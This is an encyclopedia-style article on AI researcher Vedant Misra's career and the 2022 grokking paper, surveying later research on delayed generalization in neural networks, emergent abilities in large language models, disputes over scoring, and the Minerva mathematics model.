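# Vedant Misra and the OpenAI grokking paper on delayed generalization

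## Vedant Misra's career and public statements

Vedant Misra is an artificial intelligence researcher at Google. He came to the field from physics, sold a start-up to the software company HubSpot in 2017 and then oversaw research teams at OpenAI. He and four co-authors wrote *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022), a much-discussed paper on how neural networks learn. It reported that a small network can memorize its training examples and then, after a long period without apparent improvement, learn the rule behind them. The paper called this delayed generalization "grokking", from "grok", a word the science-fiction author Robert A. Heinlein coined for understanding something completely.

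Engineers normally stop training a network once it starts to memorize, because they expect further training to make it worse. In the grokking experiments, stopping then would have prevented the network from generalizing. The experiments run on a single graphics processor, so other groups could repeat them and analyze the resulting networks. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, says the finding "spurred a lot of follow-up work". In the same article, Eric Michaud of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compares the set-up to a model organism, a simple creature that biologists study to learn about others.

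### Networks, training and generalization

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Marketing AI Institute, which runs courses and a yearly conference for marketers, makes a rough comparison between parameters and synapses in the brain, in that a model with more of them can absorb more information. The grokking network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that turn symbols into numbers. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. PaLM is more than a million times the size of the grokking network, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

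Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing the rule for a task into it. They measure how far its answers are from the right ones (the "loss"), and an algorithm adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss slightly. Each adjustment is an optimization step, and training takes thousands or millions of them.

The grokking network was a transformer, as are today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single mathematical symbols. In each layer, the representation of one token draws on information from the others. A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

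A network with enough parameters can fit all its training examples by storing them, so its score on those examples cannot show whether it has learned anything more general. Researchers test for this by holding some examples back. With the multiplication table up to 12 times 12, which has 144 entries, they might train on 72 and keep the other 72 as validation data (many writers say "test data"). A network has overfitted if it answers the training entries correctly but fails on the rest, and it has generalized if it also answers the held-back entries correctly. Its validation accuracy is the share of held-back entries it gets right.

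In an ordinary training run, the training and validation losses both fall at first. Later the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, which is the usual signal to stop. Grokking is odd because validation accuracy climbs long after this point.

### From physics to a sales start-up

Misra studied physics at Columbia University. His subjects included neutrinos, black holes and the cosmic microwave background, according to Marketing AI Institute. The me.sh profile *Vedant Misra* also lists mathematics and economics.

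Misra's earliest listed paper, *Vulnerability analysis of high dimensional complex systems* (Misra, Harmon and Bar-Yam, 2010), comes from the New England Complex Systems Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It presents a way to detect when a system with many interdependent parts is failing as a whole. The general idea comes from the brain's circuitry for recognizing patterns. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the project with a grant. The project's final report, also titled *Vulnerability Analysis of High Dimensional Complex Systems* (Misra, Harmon and colleagues, 2010), lists Misra among the graduate students, although the biographical pages on him mention no university besides Columbia.

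The test case was Internet2, a high-speed network that research institutions and companies share. When a route becomes slow, its routers send one another updates and the traffic moves elsewhere. Usually this relieves the congestion, but sometimes the traffic overloads the new route, moves again and never settles. A single update does not show which is happening, so the team reduced ten terabytes of logs to a record of when each router changed its routing table. They picked out bursts of unusual activity, aligned them in time and ran pattern-finding algorithms on them. The bursts that the network recovered from were short and formed their own cluster, while in the failures the abnormal activity persisted.

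A second paper from the institute, *Evidence of market manipulation in the financial crisis* (Misra, Lagi and Bar-Yam, 2011), argued that traders had mounted a "bear raid" on the bank Citigroup in November 2007. In a bear raid, traders borrow shares and sell them in bulk to push the price down, then buy them back cheaply and return them. Misra and his coauthors based this argument on an abnormal rise in the borrowing of Citigroup shares just as the price fell. They added that the uptick rule, a 1938 regulation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had repealed four months before the alleged raid, would have prevented it.

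Misra then founded Kemvi, a machine-learning company. VentureBeat reports that it was founded in San Francisco in 2014. The trade outlet Vator also gives 2014, but me.sh gives 2013. Kemvi raised $1 million from investors. Its software, DeepGraph, crawled blog posts, press releases, news articles and regulatory filings and extracted structured facts, such as a company's change of chief financial officer. It then used these facts to suggest people for a sales team to contact and to write each of them a tailored email. Misra told Vator that such campaigns drew average response rates of 15 to 20 percent, but he gave no exact figure for the ordinary cold emails he compared them with.

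HubSpot bought Kemvi in July 2017 on undisclosed terms and closed the product to build the technology into its own customer database. In the company's announcement, *HubSpot Acquires Kemvi to Bring Machine Learning to Sales and Marketing*, Flanagan quotes Misra as saying that business-to-business selling was "on the cusp of a complete transformation". Misra told Vator that unsolicited outreach, which had been Kemvi's business, was "less good than what HubSpot does" because people do not like it.

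### OpenAI and Google

His Google Research staff page, *Vedant Misra*, lists his next positions without dates. He led HubSpot's ML Labs team, which worked on new machine-learning products that use language, and later oversaw the Algorithms and Reasoning teams at OpenAI. According to the page, he studies what large neural networks can do and tries to make them do more, to understand "the computational principles of intelligence".

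The only source for the dates of Misra's jobs is me.sh, which lists him at HubSpot from 2017 to 2019 and at OpenAI, as a research manager, from 2019 to 2021. The papers are consistent with these dates. OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex, a language model for writing computer code, has 58 authors, including Misra and the other four who later wrote the grokking paper. The grokking paper, which came out in January 2022, lists Misra under Google, with a footnote that he was at OpenAI when the team did the work.

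Sources disagree about his first post at Google. According to me.sh, he spent 2021 to 2023 at X, the "moonshot factory" owned by Google's parent company. But *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the June 2022 paper on Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science, lists him in the Blueshift team of Google Research. Misra co-wrote the paper, so it should be more reliable on his affiliation than a profile site. It also lists him as one of four people who jointly led and advised the project. In *Minerva*, a post on Google's blog, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) thank him in particular for building the web tool that let readers browse the model's answers.

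His job in 2026 is less certain. He is most likely at Google DeepMind, but the evidence is fairly weak. The profile site me.sh lists him as working there since 2023, on reasoning and the Gemini models. According to another profile site, LLMpeople's *Vedant Misra*, he is a founding member of the core Gemini team and helped start OpenAI's multimodal team. But its link to his code leads to an account named "vedantroy", so the entry may combine two people. Google's own page confirms the employer but shows no publication after 2022.

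Vedant Misra's page on the bibliography site dblp lists works from 2010 to 2023. Besides the Codex, grokking and Minerva papers, it includes PaLM, the large test collection BIG-bench and a study of length generalization, the ability to go from short problems to longer ones of the same kind. It does not list the Citigroup paper or any of the Gemini reports that the profile sites link to him. The table gives the number of authors on each known paper because the more authors a paper has, the less it can show about Misra himself.

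| Year | Subject | Authors | Misra's place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Failures on the Internet2 network | 3 | First |
| 2011 | Trading in Citigroup shares | 3 | First |
| 2021 | Codex | 58 | 46th |
| 2022 | Grokking | 5 | Last |
| 2022 | PaLM | 67 | 35th |
| 2022 | BIG-bench | More than 400 | Alphabetical list |
| 2022 | Minerva | 14 | Last; one of four who shared the leadership |
| 2022 | Length generalization | 10 | Fifth |

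### What Misra has said in public

Misra's longest remarks are in the 2017 Vator interview. He expected that within five to ten years people's tools at work would become "increasingly symbiotic with us". People would keep "executive control" of decisions, while machines took over more of the work of collecting information and producing text. He thought this would also unsettle ideas about creativity, because most creative work combines things people have already seen, and he said generative models could already do that. He expected people to face hard questions about personhood and how much they would be comfortable leaving to machines. His prediction about text has held up well, as ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, near the early end of his range.

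Five years later he closed MAICON 2022, Marketing AI Institute's conference, in a conversation with the institute's chief executive, Paul Roetzer. He said the main story of the previous five years was that researchers could take very simple methods, change little about them and apply them to extremely large models and data sets, "and these systems just keep getting smarter and smarter". His first example was GPT-2, which "caught people by surprise". He then said people had generally assumed that such models could not solve reasoning problems and had particular trouble with mathematics and science.

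Minerva was the counterexample because, according to the institute's summary, it showed that fairly simple methods can get a model to solve hard problems "at the level of a talented high schooler or an undergraduate". The comparison to an undergraduate is generous, since Minerva answered nearly a third of its undergraduate-level questions correctly. Size was also only part of the explanation, because Minerva was PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text. That is still a simple method, but a different one from making the model bigger. The length-generalization study that Misra co-wrote in the same year found that plain fine-tuning, meaning further training on the task, left transformers poor at longer problems whatever their size. Large pretrained models did dramatically better when researchers gave them worked examples in the prompt and had them write out the steps before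 the answer.

Misra ended the conversation by saying there was "a lot of cognitive burden that could be lifted off of people", and that lifting it would free them to be creative and to work on problems they care about more.

The institute's page also has a list of "key takeaways", which is the host's summary and contains no quotations from Misra. The host writes that economic disruption and society's need to adapt should come before the existential threat of AI, and that society needs to hold back bad actors who might use AI for deepfakes, new weapons or break-ins to secure systems. The host also writes that humans remain uniquely suited to understanding what other humans want, and that marketers are learning to work with AI tools. Misra may well have said something close to each of these, but the wording and the order of priority cannot safely be attributed to him.

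In a short social media post reproduced on me.sh, Misra comments on text that people produce with AI. Unless the person prompts very skilfully, he writes, "I would often rather read the prompt you gave it than what it generated". He thinks the prompt contains the writer's real intentions and beliefs.

There is little public record of Misra's views on grokking. Quanta Magazine's account of the discovery quotes Alethea Power, who led the team, and does not mention him. None of the remarks that are certainly his deals with how networks change during training, interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside networks) or AI safety, though he may have spoken about these subjects elsewhere. His papers give the joint view of all their authors, so they are weak evidence of his own. The grokking paper speculates that pictures of a network's internal representations could one day help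 people form intuitions about new mathematical objects, but it does not attribute the idea to any one of its five authors.

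## What later work found inside networks that generalize late

The grokking paper trained its networks on small tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, but did not work out what procedure the networks had learned. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, and four colleagues investigated this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023). They used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and the activity of its units. They trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 numbers, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 optimization steps, then rose to nearly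 100 percent.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network treats each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For inputs a and b, it works like this:

1. The first layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113, so increasing a number by one always turns the point by the same angle.
2. The middle of the network combines these values using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
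3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For example, 10 + 3 can be computed on a 12-hour clock, with w equal to 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores cos(0) = 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

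The correct answer is only slightly ahead here, so the network needs more than one frequency. Adding the scores for w = 150 degrees gives the correct answer 2 points and the next-highest answers, now 3 and 11, 1 point each. On a clock with 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the next-highest answers 0.998 points, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network and tested their interpretation by deleting components of its outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies clearly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent. A weighted sum of the five corresponding cosine terms also accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the outputs. This is strong evidence, because an explanation of the weights that was only plausible would probably have failed the deletion tests.

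### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could go back through the training run and track the algorithm's development with two measures. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its outputs, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

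The run had three phases. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its examples and did not use the five frequencies. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the general algorithm was forming: excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. In the cleanup phase, which lasted until about step 14,000, weight decay (a training rule that pulls the weights toward zero) removed what was left of the memorized solution. Performance on unseen pairs did not jump until then.

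Quanta Magazine describes a University of Maryland result that is consistent with this. Researchers there put random errors into the training data, and the network first memorized them. After grokking, it gave the correct answers even for the entries that had been wrong.

Researchers can use the two measures only in retrospect, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

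Gradual hidden progress also occurs without a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a kernel machine, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. After each round, they measured which features of the input most affected the predictions, gave those features more weight and fitted the machine again. On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round, and the test loss barely changed for the first eight. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100 percent. Throughout, the matrix of feature weights steadily developed a regular striped pattern. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that such features lead to the same Fourier algorithm, which is built on sines and cosines. Their method does not use gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, so gradient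 descent cannot be the whole explanation of grokking.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks do not always learn the algorithm Nanda found. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues at MIT trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and found that some of their networks had learned a different one, which they called the "pizza".

The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the line gives the answer. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 have the same sum as 0 and 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie in the direction of 15 degrees. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center itself. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite,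 but pairs that come close still cause errors. The network reduced these errors by using several circles at once. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly a network favored the correct answer, which depends on the distance between the two inputs in a pizza network but should not in a clock network. When they isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula 75 percent. They had fixed that network's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, at a constant. The clock algorithm requires multiplying the inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values.

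According to Quanta Magazine, only about 40 percent of the algorithms the team found were varieties of the clock or the pizza, and the team could not decipher the rest. The share probably depends on which network designs the team trained. Even so, the result means that a complete explanation of one grokked network may not apply to another that learned the same task.

### Why generalization comes late

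In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the generalizing algorithm takes so long to appear. They describe a competition between two circuits, meaning parts of the network that each carry out an identifiable computation. One memorizes and the other generalizes. The memorizing circuit forms faster, but the generalizing circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller weights, so they call it more "efficient". Because weight decay favors smaller weights, it slowly shifts the network toward the generalizing circuit.

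This account predicts a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient, because each extra training example makes memorizing less efficient but doesn't affect the efficiency of a general rule. If a network has already generalized and researchers continue training it on less data than this, it should go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it "ungrokking". Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100 percent to almost zero, with a sharp change around the critical size. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the result.

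They also looked for "semi-grokking", in which a network near the critical size ends up with middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give a simpler explanation based on the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights. They argue that networks generalize well only when the norm is in a certain range. A network that starts above the range quickly fits its training examples, but generalizes only after weight decay shrinks its norm into the range. The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as it was in a toy model.

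Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on other kinds of data. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and started with unusually large weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and starting weights six times the normal size. The network fitted the reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalize only at around 1,000. They also delayed generalization in a network that predicted a property of molecules. Keeping the weight norm small almost eliminated grokking on arithmetic. These experiments show that the norm can control the delay, although Liu and colleagues admit that enlarging the starting weights is somewhat artificial. Enlarging them also does not explain why arithmetic produces grokking with ordinary starting weights. They suggest this happens because a network cannot do arithmetic on unseen pairs until it has found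 a good internal representation.

Luo and Gagné (2026) developed a geometric version of this picture in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, in which the starting points form an outer shell, the memorizing solutions form a shell inside it, and the generalizing solutions form a core. They use this geometry to derive how the delay depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of regularization (weight decay and similar constraints).

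A third explanation concerns a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents internally. In "lazy" training, the weights change so little that the network only recombines its initial random features, while in "rich" training it learns new ones. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) argues that grokking occurs when a network first fits its training examples lazily and learns useful features only later. This requires initial features that suit the task poorly, and enough data for the network to generalize but not so much that it does so immediately.

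To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. Larger constants, which make training lazier, lengthened the delay. Lowering the constant made grokking gradually disappear, even in the one-layer transformer that Nanda had used. Large starting weights also make training lazier, so this account can explain the Omnigrok results too. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a case of poor initialization, which engineers can avoid by choosing a better initial scale.

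### Grokking without weight decay

The first two explanations have difficulty accounting for grokking without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, and it still grokked. Its weight norm rose during training, but under the Omnigrok explanation, it should fall. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their own explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favors the generalizing circuit, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they did not test it.

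The lazy-to-rich account does better here, but it doesn't explain why Nanda's networks did not grok at all without some form of regularization. The networks that grokked without it were mostly shallow and used squared error as their loss. Most classification networks use cross-entropy, which decreases as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the difference to rounding errors. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its output scores, without changing its answers. Eventually the correct answer's score is so far ahead that the computer rounds every other answer's contribution to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a contribution is less than about one ten-millionth of the largest.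 The loss is then exactly zero, the correct answer no longer produces a learning signal, and progress stops. They call this "Softmax Collapse", after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

They tested the explanation in several ways. More precise arithmetic postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. Replacing the softmax with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without regularization, again while the weight norm increased. They also built an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. This eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps.

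Grokking therefore requires neither falling weights nor weight decay. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the growth of the scores. The circuit-efficiency account is still useful for runs with weight decay, where it correctly predicted ungrokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) takes a compatible view. It derives a fast lazy phase followed by a slow rich one, and holds that weight decay can trigger or speed up the change.

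*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, November 2026) is the most direct test of the idea that networks are searching for features. The researchers trained a small network to combine rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. They calculated, from the task's multiplication table alone, which 16 of 120 dimensions the network should end up using to represent its inputs. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the sines and cosines that Nanda found. When they confined the network to those 16 dimensions from the start, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. This worked even without weight decay. When they confined the network to dimensions that could not distinguish all the rearrangements, it never generalized.

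They also started some networks partway toward the right dimensions and fitted a formula for the delay to these runs. The formula predicted a median of 63,158 steps for networks without this head start, within 1.4 percent of the real figure. This supports the view that the delay is mostly the time needed to find the right features. But the calculation requires knowing the task's complete structure in advance, and no one knows that structure for ordinary language.

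Late generalization may also have more than one cause. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), similar learning curves can have different causes, and according to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

### Large language models

Grokking is hard even to define in language model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model trains on most of its data only about once, so it does not spend a long period repeating examples it has already learned. There is also no held-out set of the same task for comparison.

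Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stable. They matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. The model got better at the questions some time after its loss on the matching texts had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. The timing differed between groups, and the researchers found no "global" grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its data together and later generalizes on most tasks at once.

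Even the local result is fairly weak evidence. Li and colleagues mainly studied questions that the model eventually answered reliably, and grouped them by when it began to do so. This makes a jump in each group's accuracy almost inevitable, so only the delay is informative. They also gave each saved version of the model some instruction-following training before scoring it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the effect may therefore not come from pretraining alone.

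Muckatira and colleagues used much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They separated sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. For five of six grammatical patterns, their main model reached 80 percent accuracy first on the sentences with familiar phrases. Random divisions of the sentences rarely produced such large gaps. However, phrases that appear in the training text may be easier for other reasons, and the models could have learned the rule from related sentences. The experiment lasted only 2,000 steps and does not show a model fully fitting its data and then making no visible progress for a long time, so the result is only analogous to grokking.

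*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) applies the idea of ungrokking to the question of which rules survive pretraining. It concludes that indirect evidence can sustain a rule when the data lack direct examples, but not when they contain examples that contradict the rule.

### How much modular arithmetic can show

Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything today's networks do. Understanding one solution to it may not reveal the broader principles that make networks generalize. Belkin said researchers need to study the broader picture as well as particular cases.

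The usual reply is that such tasks serve as model organisms, as Eric Michaud put it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a good reason to use them. Nobody knows the exact rule in most large tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned something reusable or is exploiting accidental patterns in the data. In modular arithmetic, researchers know the rule and can check. Belkin also used the task in the study of kernel machines that grok, which he co-authored. This reply justifies using modular arithmetic to develop and test explanations, but it does not show that the explanations hold for large models. The MIT team found a variety of algorithms, which is a reason for caution even in generalizing from one small model to another.

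The 2022 paper directly influenced later research on delayed generalization. Nanda simplified its network and kept the same kind of task, and later studies tried to explain the delay it had reported. Its influence on interpretability as a whole is harder to establish, because Nanda and colleagues say that earlier research on circuits heavily inspired their methods, and they credit the idea of hidden progress measures to 2022 work by Barak and colleagues. The grokking paper gave them an unusually good case to try these ideas on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, citing Nanda's analysis. That analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues expected that larger models would require automated methods.

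## Sudden capability jumps, Minerva and the forecasts it beat

Grokking is a jump within one training run. People often group it with "emergent abilities", which large models have and smaller ones lack, and with results that arrive years before forecasters expected them. Each of these can happen without the other two.

Grokking is a sudden jump in a single network whose size stays fixed, and the result no longer surprises anyone. An emergent ability shows up when researchers compare finished models of different sizes, each of which may have improved steadily during its own training. Such abilities can sometimes be predicted. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues used small models that scored near zero on school mathematics problems to forecast a much larger model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 percentage points. Results can also surprise forecasters without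 a sharp jump from one model size to the next. Minerva's results showed no such jump, but in 2022 it reached a score that forecasters had expected in 2025.

### Jumps between smaller and larger models

Misra co-wrote, with many others, the 2022 papers on BIG-bench and PaLM, which both bear on emergent abilities. BIG-bench has 204 tasks for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, scores on most tasks rose smoothly as models grew, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. Small versions of GPT-3 could not add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters could. Google's LaMDA could do so only at 68 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine when an ability appears.

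The BIG-bench team measured suddenness with a score called "breakthroughness", and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula. The formula divides the total gain, from the worst score to the best, by a typical change between neighboring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). If five models of increasing size score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 percent, the total gain is 49 points and the typical change is 1, so breakthroughness is 49. For scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, it is only 4.

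PaLM's results were smoother on average. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that the model's average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks followed a log-linear trend, so each doubling of model size added about the same number of points. An average can hide jumps on single tasks if the jumps occur at different model sizes. They also reported "breakthrough capabilities" in reasoning, but they got these by combining size with prompts that led the model to write out its steps.

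Lewkowycz and colleagues published scores for three PaLM models that show how much the gain from model size depends on the task. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters got 4.1, 33.0 and 56.5 percent right. On MATH, which contains competition problems for secondary-school students, they got 1.5, 4.4 and 8.8 percent. The two increases in size were about equal in proportion, and on GSM8K the second added almost as many points as the first. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the first rise was a jump at a threshold or part of a steep, steady climb.

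### The dispute over scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a problem has ten steps and a model must get every one right, a steady improvement on single steps produces a sudden rise in correct answers:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
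|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

In their mathematical version, the loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is e^(−L × loss), if errors are independent. Small tests make the rise in accuracy look even sharper, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

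Schaeffer and colleagues' best evidence comes from GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same answers by how many symbols would need correcting, instead of whether the whole answer was correct, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, which required an exact match or gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely. They produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing suitable scores, which shows that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

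Critics replied in Quanta Magazine. Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, argued that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the Stanford team had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with continuous scores or single-step tasks.

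In Stanford HAI's *AI's ostensible emergent abilities are mirage*, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Schaeffer's paper is more cautious and explicitly does not claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. The cautious version is easier to defend, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

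Wei's reply is a good one for people who want to use a model, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. But a smooth score is useful to a forecaster if it can be converted into the chance of a fully correct answer, and the simple formula does not always convert it well. Minerva got just over 80 percent of ten-digit additions right. With the same error rate per digit, it should have got about 67 percent of 18-digit additions right, but Lewkowycz and colleagues report only a little over 20 percent.

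### Predicting the jumps

Predicting scores on particular tasks is still difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the models' general loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, were very noisy or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. Scores on a common-sense test went up and down in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes reliable prediction of task scores as a remaining challenge.

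Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets their random choices. On counting and addition tasks, the researchers found some seeds that gave sudden improvement across model sizes and others that gave steady improvement. So when a family has only one model per size, a jump may be partly due to luck.

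Because near-zero scores give little information, Van Adrichem and colleagues put hints in the prompt, either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. Without hints, their models stayed near zero on GSM8K until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words visible, models trained with less than a thousandth of that computation scored above 7 percent.

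They then modeled accuracy as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of computation, so a given amount of extra help has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor. Setting the hint level to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Across several model families and benchmarks, this method reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The forecast of 25.9 percent mentioned above used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token.

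This is the best evidence so far that a jump with scale can be predictable, but the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for a new and dangerous ability. The main results also leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero without hints. A forecaster with only the small models cannot know which cases those are.

### Grokking in arguments about risk

Emergent abilities interest people who study AI risk because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks, and Victoria Krakovna and her coauthors for this concern. Grokking is a small example of sudden change that researchers can study in detail. Nanda and colleagues presented their analysis of it as a case study in emergence, a term they use for abilities that come from longer training as well as from larger models.

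The analogy holds in one respect, since gradual change inside a network can precede a sudden rise in its score. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses this idea to predict when language models will develop induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The researchers made a separate forecast for each training run by watching for an earlier change inside the network. They had no false alarms in 18 runs where the ability could not develop. That is encouraging, though zero out of 18 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15 percent. The method also requires knowing which internal change to watch.

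The analogy is weak in other respects. A grokking network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples, while an emergent ability is a difference between separate models. The scoring argument also applies differently. The BIG-bench team found that cross-entropy loss, a continuous measure, did not jump on tasks where accuracy did. In Nanda's network, the loss on unseen examples stayed flat and then fell sharply, so the jump was not just a product of strict scoring. Grokking therefore shows that a small network can improve abruptly, but it is little evidence of how often this happens as large models grow.

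### How Minerva worked

The Minerva team further trained the three PaLM models on a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens from scientific preprints and web pages with mathematics. Ordinary processing of web pages often destroys formulas, so the team took care to preserve them.

For the MATH test, each prompt included four solved problems. The model then wrote a step-by-step solution to a new problem without a calculator or other tools, and software checked whether the final answer was equivalent to the correct one.

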